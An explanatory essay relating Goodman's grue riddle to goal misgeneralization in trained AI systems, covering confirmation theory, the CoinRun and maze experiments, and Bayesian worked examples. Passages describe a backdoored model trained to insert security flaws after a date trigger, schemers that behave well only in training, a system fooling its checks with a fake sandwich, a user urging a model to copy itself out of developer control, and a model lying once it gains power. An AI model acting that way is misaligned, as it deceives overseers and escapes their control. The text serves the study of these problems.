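# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction and the Goals of Trained AI Systems

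## Goodman's riddle

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science about reasoning from things people have observed to things they have not. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman (1906–1998) first stated it in a short 1946 paper and gave it its familiar form in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Goodman pointed out that any set of observations fits many generalizations that lead to different predictions about what comes next, and nobody can tell from the observations alone which generalization to extend to new cases. His example used emeralds and an invented word, "grue". People who build AI systems now face a similar problem. They watch a system behave well during training and have to judge what it will do elsewhere, even though many different goals would have produced the same good behavior.

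### Hume's question and Goodman's

An inductive inference goes from observed cases to unobserved ones, or to a general law. In Henderson's example, from *The Problem of Induction*, bread of a certain appearance has nourished people so far, so the next similar piece will nourish them too. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748), asked what argument leads from the premise about past bread to the conclusion about the next piece.

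Hume considered two kinds of argument that the future will resemble the past, and rejected both. A strict proof would have to show that a change in the course of nature is contradictory, but anyone can imagine, without contradiction, something that falls from the clouds and looks like snow but tastes of salt. An argument from experience would be circular, because every such argument already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Hume thought that people make the inference out of custom, so that after enough loaves have fed them, they expect the next one to do the same.

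Hume did not tell anyone to stop making inductions. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, he seldom used the word "induction", he drew up eight rules for judging causes and effects, and almost nobody before the twentieth century thought he had left a sceptical problem. He also relied on a general principle, that "like objects, plac'd in like circumstance, will always produce like effects". Goodman's riddle is about the word "like". Any two things are alike in some respects and unlike in others, so nobody can draw a prediction from the principle without settling which likenesses count. Hume asked why anyone should expect the future to resemble the past at all. Even someone who grants that it will must still answer Goodman's question about the respects in which it will do so.

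Goodman thought Hume's question, taken as a demand for a guarantee, was a pseudo-problem. He reasoned, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, that the rules of deduction have no guarantee either. People compare those rules with particular inferences they find valid, and revise whichever they trust less until the two agree, a procedure John Rawls later named reflective equilibrium. Goodman wanted to treat induction the same way, with explicit rules that separate the inductions people accept from the ones they reject. Speaks (2008), in *The problem of grue*, likewise describes Goodman as asking which inductive practices are legitimate rather than how to justify induction as a whole.

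Only some generalizations are confirmed by their instances, meaning that the instances make them more credible without proving them. A piece of copper that conducts electricity lends some support to "all copper conducts electricity". But a man in this room who is a third son lends no support to "all men in this room are third sons", even though the two inferences have the same grammatical form. Goodman called generalizations of the copper kind lawlike. They also support claims about what would happen, such as that this ring would conduct electricity if it were copper. The generalization about third sons gives no reason to think that a stranger would be a third son if he walked into the room. The obvious rule that instances confirm a generalization must therefore be limited to lawlike generalizations, and the limited rule is useless without some way to recognize them in advance.

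### The predicate "grue"

Goodman (1946), in *A Query on Confirmation*, had already shown that the trouble with the third sons goes deeper than sentences about particular rooms. Suppose that someone draws a marble from a bowl on each of ninety-nine days, ending on VE Day in May 1945, and every marble is red. We expect the hundredth to be red as well. Now let "S" apply to a marble if it is drawn by VE Day and is red, or is drawn later and is not red. All ninety-nine marbles are S. If ninety-nine red marbles support the prediction that the next is red, then ninety-nine S marbles ought to support the prediction that the next is S, which for a marble drawn after VE Day means not red.

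The emerald version has the same structure. Fix some future time *t*, say the first moment of the year 2040. Then:

An object *x* is **grue** if and only if either someone examines *x* before *t* and *x* is green, or nobody examines *x* before *t* and *x* is blue.

This definition does not require anything to change color, though many people first think it does. Goodman himself called this a common misunderstanding. A green emerald that a jeweler examined in 2020 is grue, and it will still be both green and grue after 2040, because the examination took place before *t*. An emerald that nobody examines before *t* is grue only if it is blue, and it may have been blue in the rock for millions of years. If all emeralds are grue, then miners and jewelers happen to examine all the green ones before *t*, and no stone changes at *t*.

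The conflict takes only a few steps. Let a gemologist have a notebook of a thousand emeralds, all examined before *t* and all green.

1. For a stone examined before *t*, being grue and being green come to the same thing. Every entry that reads "green" could therefore read "grue" with no loss of truth.
2. By the rule about instances, the thousand entries confirm "all emeralds are green". By the same rule they confirm "all emeralds are grue", and to the same degree.
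3. Take the first emerald that anyone examines for the first time after *t*. On the first generalization it is green. On the second it is grue, and since nobody examined it before *t*, that makes it blue.
4. It cannot be both.

Hume had already allowed that the next emerald might be blue. Goodman added that the reasoning that supports green supports blue equally well. Assuming that nature is uniform doesn't help, since a world of grue emeralds is perfectly uniform with respect to grueness. Replacing "blue" with "red" or "round", or moving *t* by an hour, produces another predicate that fits the recorded observations as well as "green" does. A rule that supports every prediction about the next stone gives no guidance about it, so the rule about instances must be abandoned, or at least restricted to certain predicates. Goodman called a predicate or hypothesis projectible if observed instances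 of it support it for unobserved cases. The riddle is to say what makes "green" projectible and "grue" not.

Another example in the 1946 paper, which Goodman credits to the philosopher Carl Hempel, shows how much the confirmation of a prediction can depend on how the evidence is described. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and exactly every third ball is red. After ninety-six tosses, it seems an observer should be very confident that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red, red. Goodman applied a theory of confirmation that Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had just published. If the evidence is described as a list of single tosses, the prediction's degree of confirmation is two thirds times two thirds times one third, or about 0.15. If the same tosses are described as thirty-two triples, each with the pattern non-red, non-red, red, it is 1.

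Goodman saw two problems with requiring a description of the evidence to include everything, such as the order that the first description left out. First, even if the ninety-six colors had come in no pattern, the whole sequence could be treated as a single pattern with one instance, and the theory would then give probability 1 to its exact repetition over the next ninety-six tosses. Second, the evidence would have to include the date of each toss, and then nothing could ever repeat. People do select patterns to project, and they do it well, but Goodman said nobody had yet managed to formulate the criteria they use.

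### Why the date does not settle it

Almost everyone first replies that grue is a cheat because its definition mentions a time. "Green" describes how a thing looks, while "grue" also depends on when someone examined it. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap formalized this reply by proposing that purely qualitative predicates are projectible, while those that refer to particular places, times or objects are at best doubtful.

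Goodman's answer needs a second invented word. Something is **bleen** if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is blue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is green. The four possible cases for green and blue things are these:

| | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Someone examines it before *t* | grue | bleen |
| Nobody examines it before *t* | bleen | grue |

An English speaker reads the table from the column headings to the cells, and needs the date to work out which things are grue. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic color words would have to learn "green" from a dictionary. It would say that a thing is green if and only if either someone examines it before *t* and it is grue, or nobody examines it before *t* and it is bleen. The left-hand column confirms this definition, which mentions *t*, so in their language "green" is the contrived word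 that depends on a date. The two vocabularies are exactly symmetrical, so the form of a definition alone gives no reason to prefer "green" unless someone has already decided which vocabulary to start from.

Speaks raises two more difficulties for the ban on dates. Some good inductions are about a particular period or place, and the ban would rule them out. The argument also doesn't need a date, because a predicate can behave like "grue" without mentioning any time or place. It can use weight, for example, which is as legitimate a property as color. Suppose that every emerald anyone has examined weighs less than a tonne. Then "green and under a tonne, or blue and at least a tonne" is true of all of them, as "green" is, but it applies to heavier emeralds only if they are blue.

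Richard Swinburne, a British philosopher, found an asymmetry between green and grue that remains after the translation. A person can tell whether a stone is green without knowing the date or who has examined it before, but can't tell whether it is grue without that information. This seems true of people like us, but it is less clear that it answers the riddle. How easy a predicate is to check depends on who is checking, and someone would still have to explain why the regularities in the world should follow the predicates that humans can easily apply by sight.

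### Entrenchment

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of how people have used predicates, not on a flaw in "grue" itself. People have made many successful predictions using "green", or other predicates that apply to exactly the same things, but hardly any using "grue". Goodman called this record of use a predicate's entrenchment. When two conflicting hypotheses fit the evidence equally well, the one with the better entrenched predicate overrides the other.

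Under Goodman's full definition, a hypothesis is projectible if it meets four conditions: it has some positive instances (supported), it has no counterexamples (unviolated), some cases remain unexamined (unexhausted), and every hypothesis that conflicts with it is overridden. Before *t*, "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both meet the first three conditions, so only the fourth separates them. If two conflicting hypotheses meet the first three and neither overrides the other, Goodman classed both as nonprojectible, which leaves the question open until more evidence comes in. The theory does not rule out every new predicate, since a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from an older one that it derives from.

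This is a plausible description of what people do, but the standard objection is that it is only a description. Karl Popper, borrowing a case from Bertrand Russell that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, considered a person who out of mental habit does not follow the usual inductive rules. If the only support for the rules is that most minds work that way, the only criticism anyone can make of this person is that they are unusual. The same applies to a community that has always said "grue". For them "grue" is entrenched and "green" is not, so by Goodman's test they are right to predict blue.

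Successful predictions alone do not favor "green" over "grue", either. Before *t*, every prediction about emeralds that succeeded with "green" would also have succeeded with "grue". "Green" has the better record because people happened to use it.

Goodman would not have been much troubled. He held that the most anyone could give, for induction or deduction, was an orderly account of accepted practice, and that Hume had been basically right about custom. This position is consistent, but it does not help someone who wants to know the color of the next emerald. Entrenchment explains which colors English speakers and grue speakers will predict for emeralds found after *t*, but at least one group will be wrong about every new stone. Other philosophers have therefore looked for a firmer basis, such as real similarities in nature or the simplicity of the hypotheses.

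### How a system is trained

The AI systems that raise this problem are mostly neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Developers adjust these settings with a learning algorithm rather than by hand. The algorithm repeatedly tries the system on a task, scores its behavior, and shifts the settings slightly toward a better score. The score may measure how closely the system matches examples of correct answers, or it may be a reward, a number that a person or a program assigns to the system's actions. The training distribution is the range of situations used in this process, with their frequencies. Deployment is the period after training when people use the system, often in situations that the training distribution did not cover.

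The score depends only on the system's behavior, so two goals that lead to the same actions throughout training earn the same score, just as "green" and "grue" fit the same entries in the notebook. The algorithm still produces one system, which acts in a particular way in new situations. Inductive bias is whatever leads a learning algorithm to one hypothesis rather than another when both fit its training data. Every learning algorithm has some, and it plays the role that habit plays for Goodman's English speakers. It determines how the system acts in new situations, which may or may not be what its developers intended.

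## Rival goals that fit the same training

The generalizations about green and grue emeralds conflict only over stones that nobody examines before *t*. Goals can conflict in the same way, only over situations that training left out. To state this exactly, treat a goal as a rule that ranks the available actions in every situation a system might face, and let *G* be the intended goal, the one the developers want the system to have. Then:

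A goal *H* is a **rival goal** if and only if *H* ranks the actions as *G* does in every training situation, but differently in at least one situation outside training.

Anyone can build a rival mechanically:

1. Choose a condition *X* that holds in every training situation and fails in some situation outside training. "The date is before 2040" may do, and so will "this situation came up in training".
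2. Choose any goal *Q* that ranks the actions differently from *G* in at least one situation where *X* fails.
3. Let *H* rank the actions as *G* does where *X* holds, and as *Q* does everywhere else.

The recipe works for any intended goal and puts almost no limit on *Q*. If *G* is "answer the user honestly", *Q* can be "flatter the user" or "recite the alphabet". Suppose only ten situations lie outside training, with three actions available in each. Three actions can be ranked in six ways, so there are 6¹⁰, or about 60 million, ways to rank the actions across all ten situations. One is the intended ranking, and each of the others belongs to a rival goal.

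Whether a goal's definition has two parts depends on which goals we start from, as with "green" and "grue". If *J* follows *Q* where *X* holds and *G* everywhere else, then *G* can be defined as "*H* where *X* holds, and *J* everywhere else". The two-part definition of *H* is therefore no reason to reject it as contrived.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson drew the same connection in *Reform AI Alignment* (2023). He presented grue as a much simpler problem than a system that behaves well in order to deceive, but one that the learning theory of the 1980s already could not solve. That theory mostly offers guarantees about new cases from the same distribution as the training data, while a rival goal differs from the intended one only on cases outside that distribution.

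### The learner's induction and the observer's

A learning algorithm generalizes from training data to a policy, which is a rule for how the system acts in every situation. People who observe the trained system make a different induction, from its behavior to its goal. Either induction can be wrong when the other is right, though the two are easy to confuse because both start from good behavior in training.

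In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut describes a robot that learns to make coffee on a surface holding only mugs and ingredients, then encounters a surface with a vase on it. The training data are consistent with breaking the vase being good, bad or neutral. The policy the robot has learned will still determine what it does around the vase, but developers who have only watched it on surfaces without one can't tell what that will be. If they test it with a vase and it knocks the vase over, the test corrects their belief about the robot without changing its policy. Developers could also misjudge a robot whose policy protects fragile things in general. If they have only seen it go around one vase, they might think it was taking the shortest route.

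Goodman's riddle applies both to training a system and to inferring its goals, because the training data fit many policies and the behavior that people observe fits many goals. More training data can change the policy, but more tests, or a look at the system's internal workings, can only change what people believe about the system.

### Three kinds of rival

A **switching goal** has the same structure as grue. It is the intended goal up to some date or condition, and another goal after that. In *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe training a model to write good code when the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. After ordinary safety training set in 2023, the model still inserted the flaws in 2024. A network can therefore have a switching goal and keep it through training that never reaches the switch. The researchers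 deliberately trained the model to switch, so the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary training would ever produce a switching goal.

A **natural proxy** is a rival goal that is simple and unified in its own right. Suppose a jeweler praises an apprentice for every emerald he buys at a market where emeralds are the only green stones. The goals "buy emeralds" and "buy green stones" lead to the same purchases there, but at a market that also sells green jade, only the second would lead him to buy the jade.

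A system may also have a **different motive for the same behavior**. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues consider a system that learns to put food in a room, where a camera, a scale and a person check the result. It might bring a sandwich so that there is food in the room, or so that the checks come out right. Both motives lead to the same behavior until the system can pass the checks with a fake that weighs as much as a sandwich and looks like one to the camera and the person. A more worrying example is a schemer, which behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal. Motives that would lead to the same actions in every situation are not rivals under the definition.

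These kinds overlap, since "pass the checks" is also a fairly simple goal. But natural proxies need separate attention because the usual replies to Goodman don't rule them out. Those replies fault "grue" for mentioning a date, for grouping unlike things together, or for not being a word anyone uses. Even if one of them succeeded completely, it would rule out "buy emeralds until 2040 and rubies afterwards" but not "buy green stones", because "green" is the predicate that these replies are meant to defend.

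Goodman's own theory may not settle the question either. "Emerald" and "green" are both well entrenched, so if neither hypothesis overrides the other, the theory doesn't choose between them. A philosopher can leave the question open, but the apprentice at the second market has to either buy the jade or walk past it.

### The CoinRun experiment

The best-known demonstration of a natural proxy is in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the level, and nothing else earns a reward. The network played from the pixels on the screen and was trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. In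 every training level the coin was at the right-hand end, next to a wall, so a network trying to get the coin would have made the same moves as one trying to go right.

They then put the coin in random places. The network still jumped the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. This is **goal misgeneralization**, in which a system keeps its skills in new situations but competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the network had also lost its skills and run into the first enemy, that would have been an ordinary failure of capability. The reward was specified correctly, since it was only ever given for getting the coin.

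A character that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so measuring how far the network ignored them requires a baseline. Langosco and colleagues worked out how often a player that could not see the coin would miss it, and their network missed it less often. In *CoinRun* (2023), Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different baseline. Their network collected the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 55.50% for a crude program that only moved and jumped to the right. They thought the small advantage probably came from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. They also show one level in which the trained character jumps against the right-hand wall forever with the coin visible behind it.

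Evidence from inside the network supports the same conclusion. The algorithm trains two connected parts, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates the remaining reward. Langosco and colleagues showed the critic 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a coin. Its estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, also found signs that a CoinRun network's internal state does not represent the coin.

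"Go right" was still only the observers' hypothesis, and "go to the wall" also fitted everything they had seen. Langosco and colleagues tested the two by making the end wall passable. The character reached it 114 times and went through every time, which favors "go right". Yet the critic gave its highest estimates just before the wall, where the coin had been in training. So two parts of one system had generalized differently from the same training.

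The same paper writes the observer's induction as a formula. If *R* is a possible goal and *τ* is the path a system takes, then

P(*R* | *τ*) ∝ P(*τ* | *R*) × P(*R*).

After someone has watched the system, the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior (its probability beforehand) multiplied by how probable that goal makes the observed path. Langosco and colleagues concede that it is generally hard to define a useful prior over goals. Goodman's problem returns here, because someone has to decide how much prior probability to give the grue-like goals.

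### Mazes, keys and a bad guide

The other experiments in the 2022 paper varied the kind of proxy. In one, the network controlled a mouse in a maze, with cheese always in the upper right corner during training. When the cheese was somewhere else, the mouse still went to the corner. In other training runs, the researchers placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner. The network did better with larger regions, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

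In another maze the reward was a yellow diagonal line in a random place, so no position could serve as a proxy. The test offered a yellow gem and a red line. The mouse went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those where it had to cross the line to get there. Whether the network misgeneralized depends on whether the developers wanted it to seek lines or yellow things. The training data fit both goals, and neither "yellow" nor "line" is the kind of predicate a philosopher would rule out.

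The third game rewarded the network for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, but the network still went out of its way to gather all the keys before it opened the last chest. Collecting keys, which was useful only as a means of opening chests, had come to work like a goal.

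Langosco and colleagues designed their environments to elicit the problem, but Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, report a case that arose without such design. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit colored spheres in an order that changed each time, with a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training it often had an expert partner, a program that visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its past reward. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which was a failure of capability and lowered its score much less.

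Goal misgeneralization has no agreed definition. Armstrong and colleagues require the system to act roughly as if it were optimally pursuing both the intended goal and a proxy in training, but only the proxy in the new environment. Langosco and colleagues require goal-directed behavior and low reward, though *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they never formally define how low the reward must be. Shah and colleagues add that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting, but they don't require it to represent a goal internally. CoinRun seems to be a clear case under any of these definitions.

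### Adding cases that separate the goals

The obvious remedy is to train on cases where the intended goal and the proxy lead to different actions. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of CoinRun's training levels, the network went for the coin far more reliably, and larger shares helped more. They did not test any share between zero and 2%.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten in three similar maze games. With standard training, which maximizes average reward, the network in two of the games kept pursuing the proxy until about 10% of levels were distinguishing. In the third, about 1% was enough to prevent this. The 2% from CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

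They also prove a result that explains why a few such levels may not be enough. Let *α* be the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, and let the total reward in any level lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on the other levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average reward is at most *α* below the best possible. Real training stops within some *ε* of the best possible average reward, so it can stop at this policy if *α* is no larger than *ε*. If one training level in a hundred distinguishes the goals, the policy loses at most 0.01 of average reward in training, but it may lose nearly all the available reward in a deployment where almost every level distinguishes them. The theorem shows only that this can happen, and the algorithm's inductive bias determines whether it does.

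If training includes even one level that distinguishes the proxy from the intended goal, the proxy is, strictly speaking, no longer a rival goal, because it conflicts with some of the data. Goodman's gemologist would drop a generalization after finding a clear counterexample. But an algorithm that maximizes average reward penalizes the proxy only slightly, so in practice the problem extends to goals that fit the training data almost perfectly.

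Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied the alternative of minimizing the worst regret, where regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets and the best it could have got. A second program searches for levels where the network's regret is high and feeds them back into training. If the network ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels with the cheese elsewhere, so those levels become more common. The developers don't need to know in advance what the proxy is. In the ideal version, a policy within *ε* of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within *ε* of the best possible reward under any mixture of the available levels. Working versions didn't achieve this guarantee but usually beat standard training. In the game where the proxy was a corner of the maze, all of them succeeded with 1% distinguishing levels. The strongest version, which used the exact value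 of the best achievable reward, succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

The method has two requirements that may be hard to meet outside a maze. Levels that distinguish the rival goals must be available, or the second program must be able to create them, and the reward must be correct in these unusual cases. The forum post *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes a broadly similar approach for language models. It suggests generating training scenarios around key decisions, such as one in which a user argues persuasively that the model should copy itself out of its developer's control to prevent a disaster. Such a scenario distinguishes a model with the intended goal from one that does whatever the user makes a good case for.

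No finite list of added cases rules out every rival goal, because anyone can redefine *X* to cover the enlarged training set and build new switching goals in the same way. Distinguishing cases work against natural proxies because relatively few simple goals fit any given training, and each well-chosen case rules out some of them. They do much less against switching goals, and developers who rely on distinguishing cases are assuming that the algorithm would not pick a switching goal anyway.

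### Learners that ask

A person who saw the CoinRun training levels might ask whether the goal was the coin or the wall. Taylor and colleagues proposed in 2016 that a learning system should also ask about such ambiguities, under the name inductive ambiguity identification. They retell a parable about an army's neural network that seemed to tell Soviet tanks from American ones but had learned to detect brightness, because all the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and those of American tanks on a cloudy day. A better system would detect that it had no pictures of Soviet tanks on cloudy days and ask its users how to classify them.

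In an existing framework called "knows what it knows" learning, the learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and classifies a new case only when all of them agree. Otherwise it reports that the case is ambiguous, and a person supplies the answer, which eliminates some hypotheses. Efficient methods exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the useful guarantees hold only if one hypothesis in the set is correct.

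If the set contains every rival that the recipe can produce, then for every new case some hypothesis disagrees with the rest, and the learner has to ask about every case. It can stop asking only if somebody has left most of the grue-like hypotheses out of the set, and Goodman wanted a rule for deciding which ones to leave out.

Asking a person to pick the intended goal can work when there are few candidates. Armstrong and colleagues let a learner explore 50 CoinRun levels, without reward and with the coin in random places, and compare them with what it had seen in training. It formed two hypotheses about the reward, corresponding to reaching the right-hand end and reaching the coin. A person could tell which was intended from one picture of each. After that single answer and some further training, the character collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard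 network. A cautious version that pursued both goals without human input collected it in 65.42%.

Getting a system to detect on its own when it should ask for help is harder. Trinh and Nguyen let a CoinRun agent call on a mentor, which consistently improved its results, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after things had already gone wrong. Plaut, who worked on a follow-up, describes all the methods as moderately successful at best. Several sophisticated detectors of unfamiliar situations did no better than asking at random. One of the two best methods gave the agent some chance of asking at every time step, so an agent that wandered without finding the coin would probably get help eventually. Plaut points out that this works only because reaching the wall does no harm in CoinRun.

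## Whether past behavior supports every rival equally

When a system behaves perfectly throughout training, its developers may take this as a sign that it has the intended goal. A skeptic can reply that it is no sign at all:

1. The intended goal and any rival goal predict the same behavior in training.
2. Evidence that two hypotheses predict equally well does not favor either of them.
3. Therefore, good behavior in training does not favor the intended goal over any rival.
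4. Therefore, good behavior in training gives no reason to expect the intended goal.

The first premise needs some care because a goal predicts behavior only together with an assumption about how well the system pursues it. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) sets a suitably strict standard, counting two hypotheses about a system as behaviorally equivalent under a set of tests if they assign the same probability to every possible body of test results. Two goals could recommend the same moves and still fail this standard if half-trained networks with those goals would make different mistakes. Developers might then learn something from a record of early mistakes that they would not learn from a perfect record. But a skeptic can always construct a rival that also predicts the mistakes, so the premise holds for at least some rivals.

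The second premise follows from Bayes' rule, the formula that Langosco and colleagues applied to a system's path. Applied to the training record *E*, once for the intended goal *G* and once for a rival *H*, it gives

P(*G* | *E*) / P(*H* | *E*) = [P(*G*) / P(*H*)] × [P(*E* | *G*) / P(*E* | *H*)].

The left side is the ratio of *G*'s probability to *H*'s, given the evidence. The first factor on the right is the ratio of their priors, and the last is the likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each goal makes the record. If both goals make the record equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. Sober draws the same conclusion about emeralds in *No Model, No Inference*. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the stones recorded in the notebook are green, so any difference in their final probabilities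 must come from their priors.

The skeptic is therefore right about step 3. Step 4 does not follow from it, as a small example with numbers shows.

### A thousand perfect episodes

Suppose developers consider four hypotheses about a system before they see it act. The first is that it aims at the intended goal but errs at random in 1% of episodes. The other three are that it has exactly the intended goal, a natural proxy for that goal, or a goal that switches only outside training. Under each of these three, it makes no errors in training. The system then completes 1,000 episodes perfectly.

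| Hypothesis | Prior | After 100 perfect episodes | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-prone system | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.00004 |
| Intended goal | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Natural proxy | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Switching goal | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |

Each probability in the last column is the prior multiplied by the probability of a perfect record under that hypothesis, then divided by the sum of all four products. The probability of a perfect record is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, for the error-prone system and 1 for the others. The products are about 0.00002, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, which add up to roughly 0.5.

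The record doubled the probability of the intended goal, so it gave the developers a reason to expect that goal, and step 4 is false. But it also doubled the probability of each rival, so the intended goal is still twice as probable as the proxy and six times as probable as the switching goal. All the probability that the three goals gained came from the error-prone system, which has almost none left, so another million perfect episodes would leave the intended goal at 0.6.

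### Two meanings of "confirm"

Carnap, who had wanted to ban dates from projectible predicates, later distinguished two senses in which evidence can confirm a hypothesis (quoted in Fitelson, *Logical Foundations of Evidential Support*). Confirmation as firmness is how probable the hypothesis is given the evidence, and confirmation as increase in firmness is how much the evidence raises that probability.

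Evidence can support a hypothesis without making it more probable than its denial. In one of Fitelson's examples, someone draws a card at random from a standard deck and learns that it is a ten or a jack. This raises the probability that it is a face card from 12 in 52, about 0.23, to 0.5. Sober notes more extreme cases, such as evidence that raises a probability from one in ten million to one in a hundred. Evidence can also count against a hypothesis that remains highly probable, as when it lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.94.

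Grue seems paradoxical partly because people confuse the two meanings of "confirm". An entry in the Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2005) lists some principles that Hempel had endorsed. One is the rule about instances, which is false in the sense of firmness, because a single black raven does not in general make it probable that all ravens are black. Another is that the hypotheses a piece of evidence confirms must be consistent with one another. This holds for two conflicting hypotheses if "confirm" means "make more probable than not", but the same evidence can raise the probability of both, as it did for all three goals in the table.

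Scientists often have evidence that supports several incompatible theories. Sprenger (2020), in *The Paradoxes of Confirmation*, gives the example of Einstein's work on the photoelectric effect, which supported the idea that light comes in discrete quanta and thereby supported several versions of quantum theory that contradict one another. Scientists did not dismiss the work as evidence for that reason. A gemologist can likewise accept that a thousand green stones support the grue hypothesis and still think the hypothesis extremely improbable.

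Sprenger describes the usual Bayesian answer to Goodman in just these terms. The evidence supports both hypotheses, but it does not support them equally. Whether the second half of this answer is correct depends on how one measures support, and the worked example gives a different answer for different measures:

| Hypothesis | New probability minus prior | New probability divided by prior | Probability of the record if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if false |
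|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | 0.30 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Natural proxy | 0.15 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Switching goal | 0.05 | 2 | 2.1 |

Sober prefers the difference, shown in the first column of numbers, for a reason he credits to the philosopher Ellery Eells. A rise from 0.1 to 0.9 seems a much bigger change than a rise from 0.0001 to 0.001, but dividing the new probability by the old ranks the second rise higher. Fitelson defends the last measure (strictly, its logarithm, which gives the same order) because it is highest whenever the evidence proves the hypothesis. By either measure, past behavior supports the intended goal more than it supports the rivals.

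The intended goal gets more support on these measures only because the developers gave it a higher prior, so this result shouldn't reassure them much. If the priors of the intended goal and the proxy were swapped, the same thousand episodes would support the proxy more.

Bayes' rule does not determine what that prior opinion should be. Sprenger takes priors to come from theory, earlier observations and scientific judgment. Sober is stricter. He doubts that a hypothesis has an objective prior unless some chance process determines whether it is true, and he treats a merely personal prior as only a fact about the person who has it. He thinks people find green more plausible than grue because they believe that emeralds share a physical structure that determines their color. Simplicity, natural kinds and the measured biases of learning algorithms are the main candidates for making one hypothesis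 about a system's goals more plausible than another, though whether a prior based on them counts as evidence is a separate question.

### What the record implies about the next case

Developers usually care more about what the system will do in a new situation than about what its goal is called. Sober shows that, contrary to Goodman's assumption, evidence can support a generalization without supporting its next instance. If two balls are each red or green with equal probability, independently of each other, learning that the first is green raises the probability that both are green from 0.25 to 0.5, but the probability that the second is green stays at 0.5.

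In the worked example, a perfect training record can even make good behavior in a new situation less probable. Suppose the proxy and the switching goal would both lead to bad behavior in a situation outside training. Before the training record, the probability of good behavior there was 0.3 from the intended goal plus 0.5 × 0.99 from the error-prone system, or about 0.8. After a thousand perfect episodes it is 0.6. The record doubled the probability of the intended goal, but it also eliminated the error-prone system, which would nearly always have behaved well there. If that system would instead have certainly failed in the new situation, the probability of good behavior would have risen from 0.3 to 0.6. So to work out what a clean record implies about new cases, developers need to consider what the hypotheses it ruled out would have predicted.

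Evidence on which the goals disagree shifts the odds between them much faster. In CoinRun, Armstrong and colleagues' crude right-moving program got a randomly placed coin in 55.5% of levels. Suppose the natural proxy is "go right" and the system gets the coin in ten random levels out of ten. A coin-seeker would always do this, but a player like the crude program would do it with probability 0.555¹⁰, or about 0.003. Ten episodes therefore multiply the odds of the intended goal against the proxy by about 360, where a thousand ordinary ones had left them unchanged. The proxy's probability drops to about 0.001 and the intended goal's rises to 0.86. The switching goal's probability also rises, to 0.14, if its switch still lies ahead.

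### Arvan's argument

The philosopher Marcus Arvan uses rivals of this last kind to argue against alignment research. In *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, an opinion article for Scientific American, Arvan (2025) argues that nobody can ever reliably establish that a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, is aligned with human values.

He first argues that people can give such a model an unlimited variety of prompts and situations, so there is in practice no limit to the number of functions it might have learned. A function here is a rule that links the model's inputs to its outputs. Any evidence about which function it has learned comes from a tiny part of those prompts and situations. For instance, no model has ever held real power over humanity, so researchers can only simulate such a situation, say by letting a model control imaginary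 infrastructure, and hope that the result carries over.

Arvan then compares two functions a model might learn. The first is "tell humans the truth". The second is to tell humans the truth until the model gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and from then on to lie in pursuit of its own goals. Both fit all the data from before that date equally well. He concludes that no research can show which one a model has learned until it is too late to prevent the harm.

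He does not think better goals would help, because a model might learn a misaligned interpretation of whatever goal its developers choose. He thinks examining the model's internal workings would not help either, since researchers can study those only in a limited range of situations too. In his view, people can adequately align models only as they align one another, through police, armies and social practices that reward good behavior and deter bad behavior.

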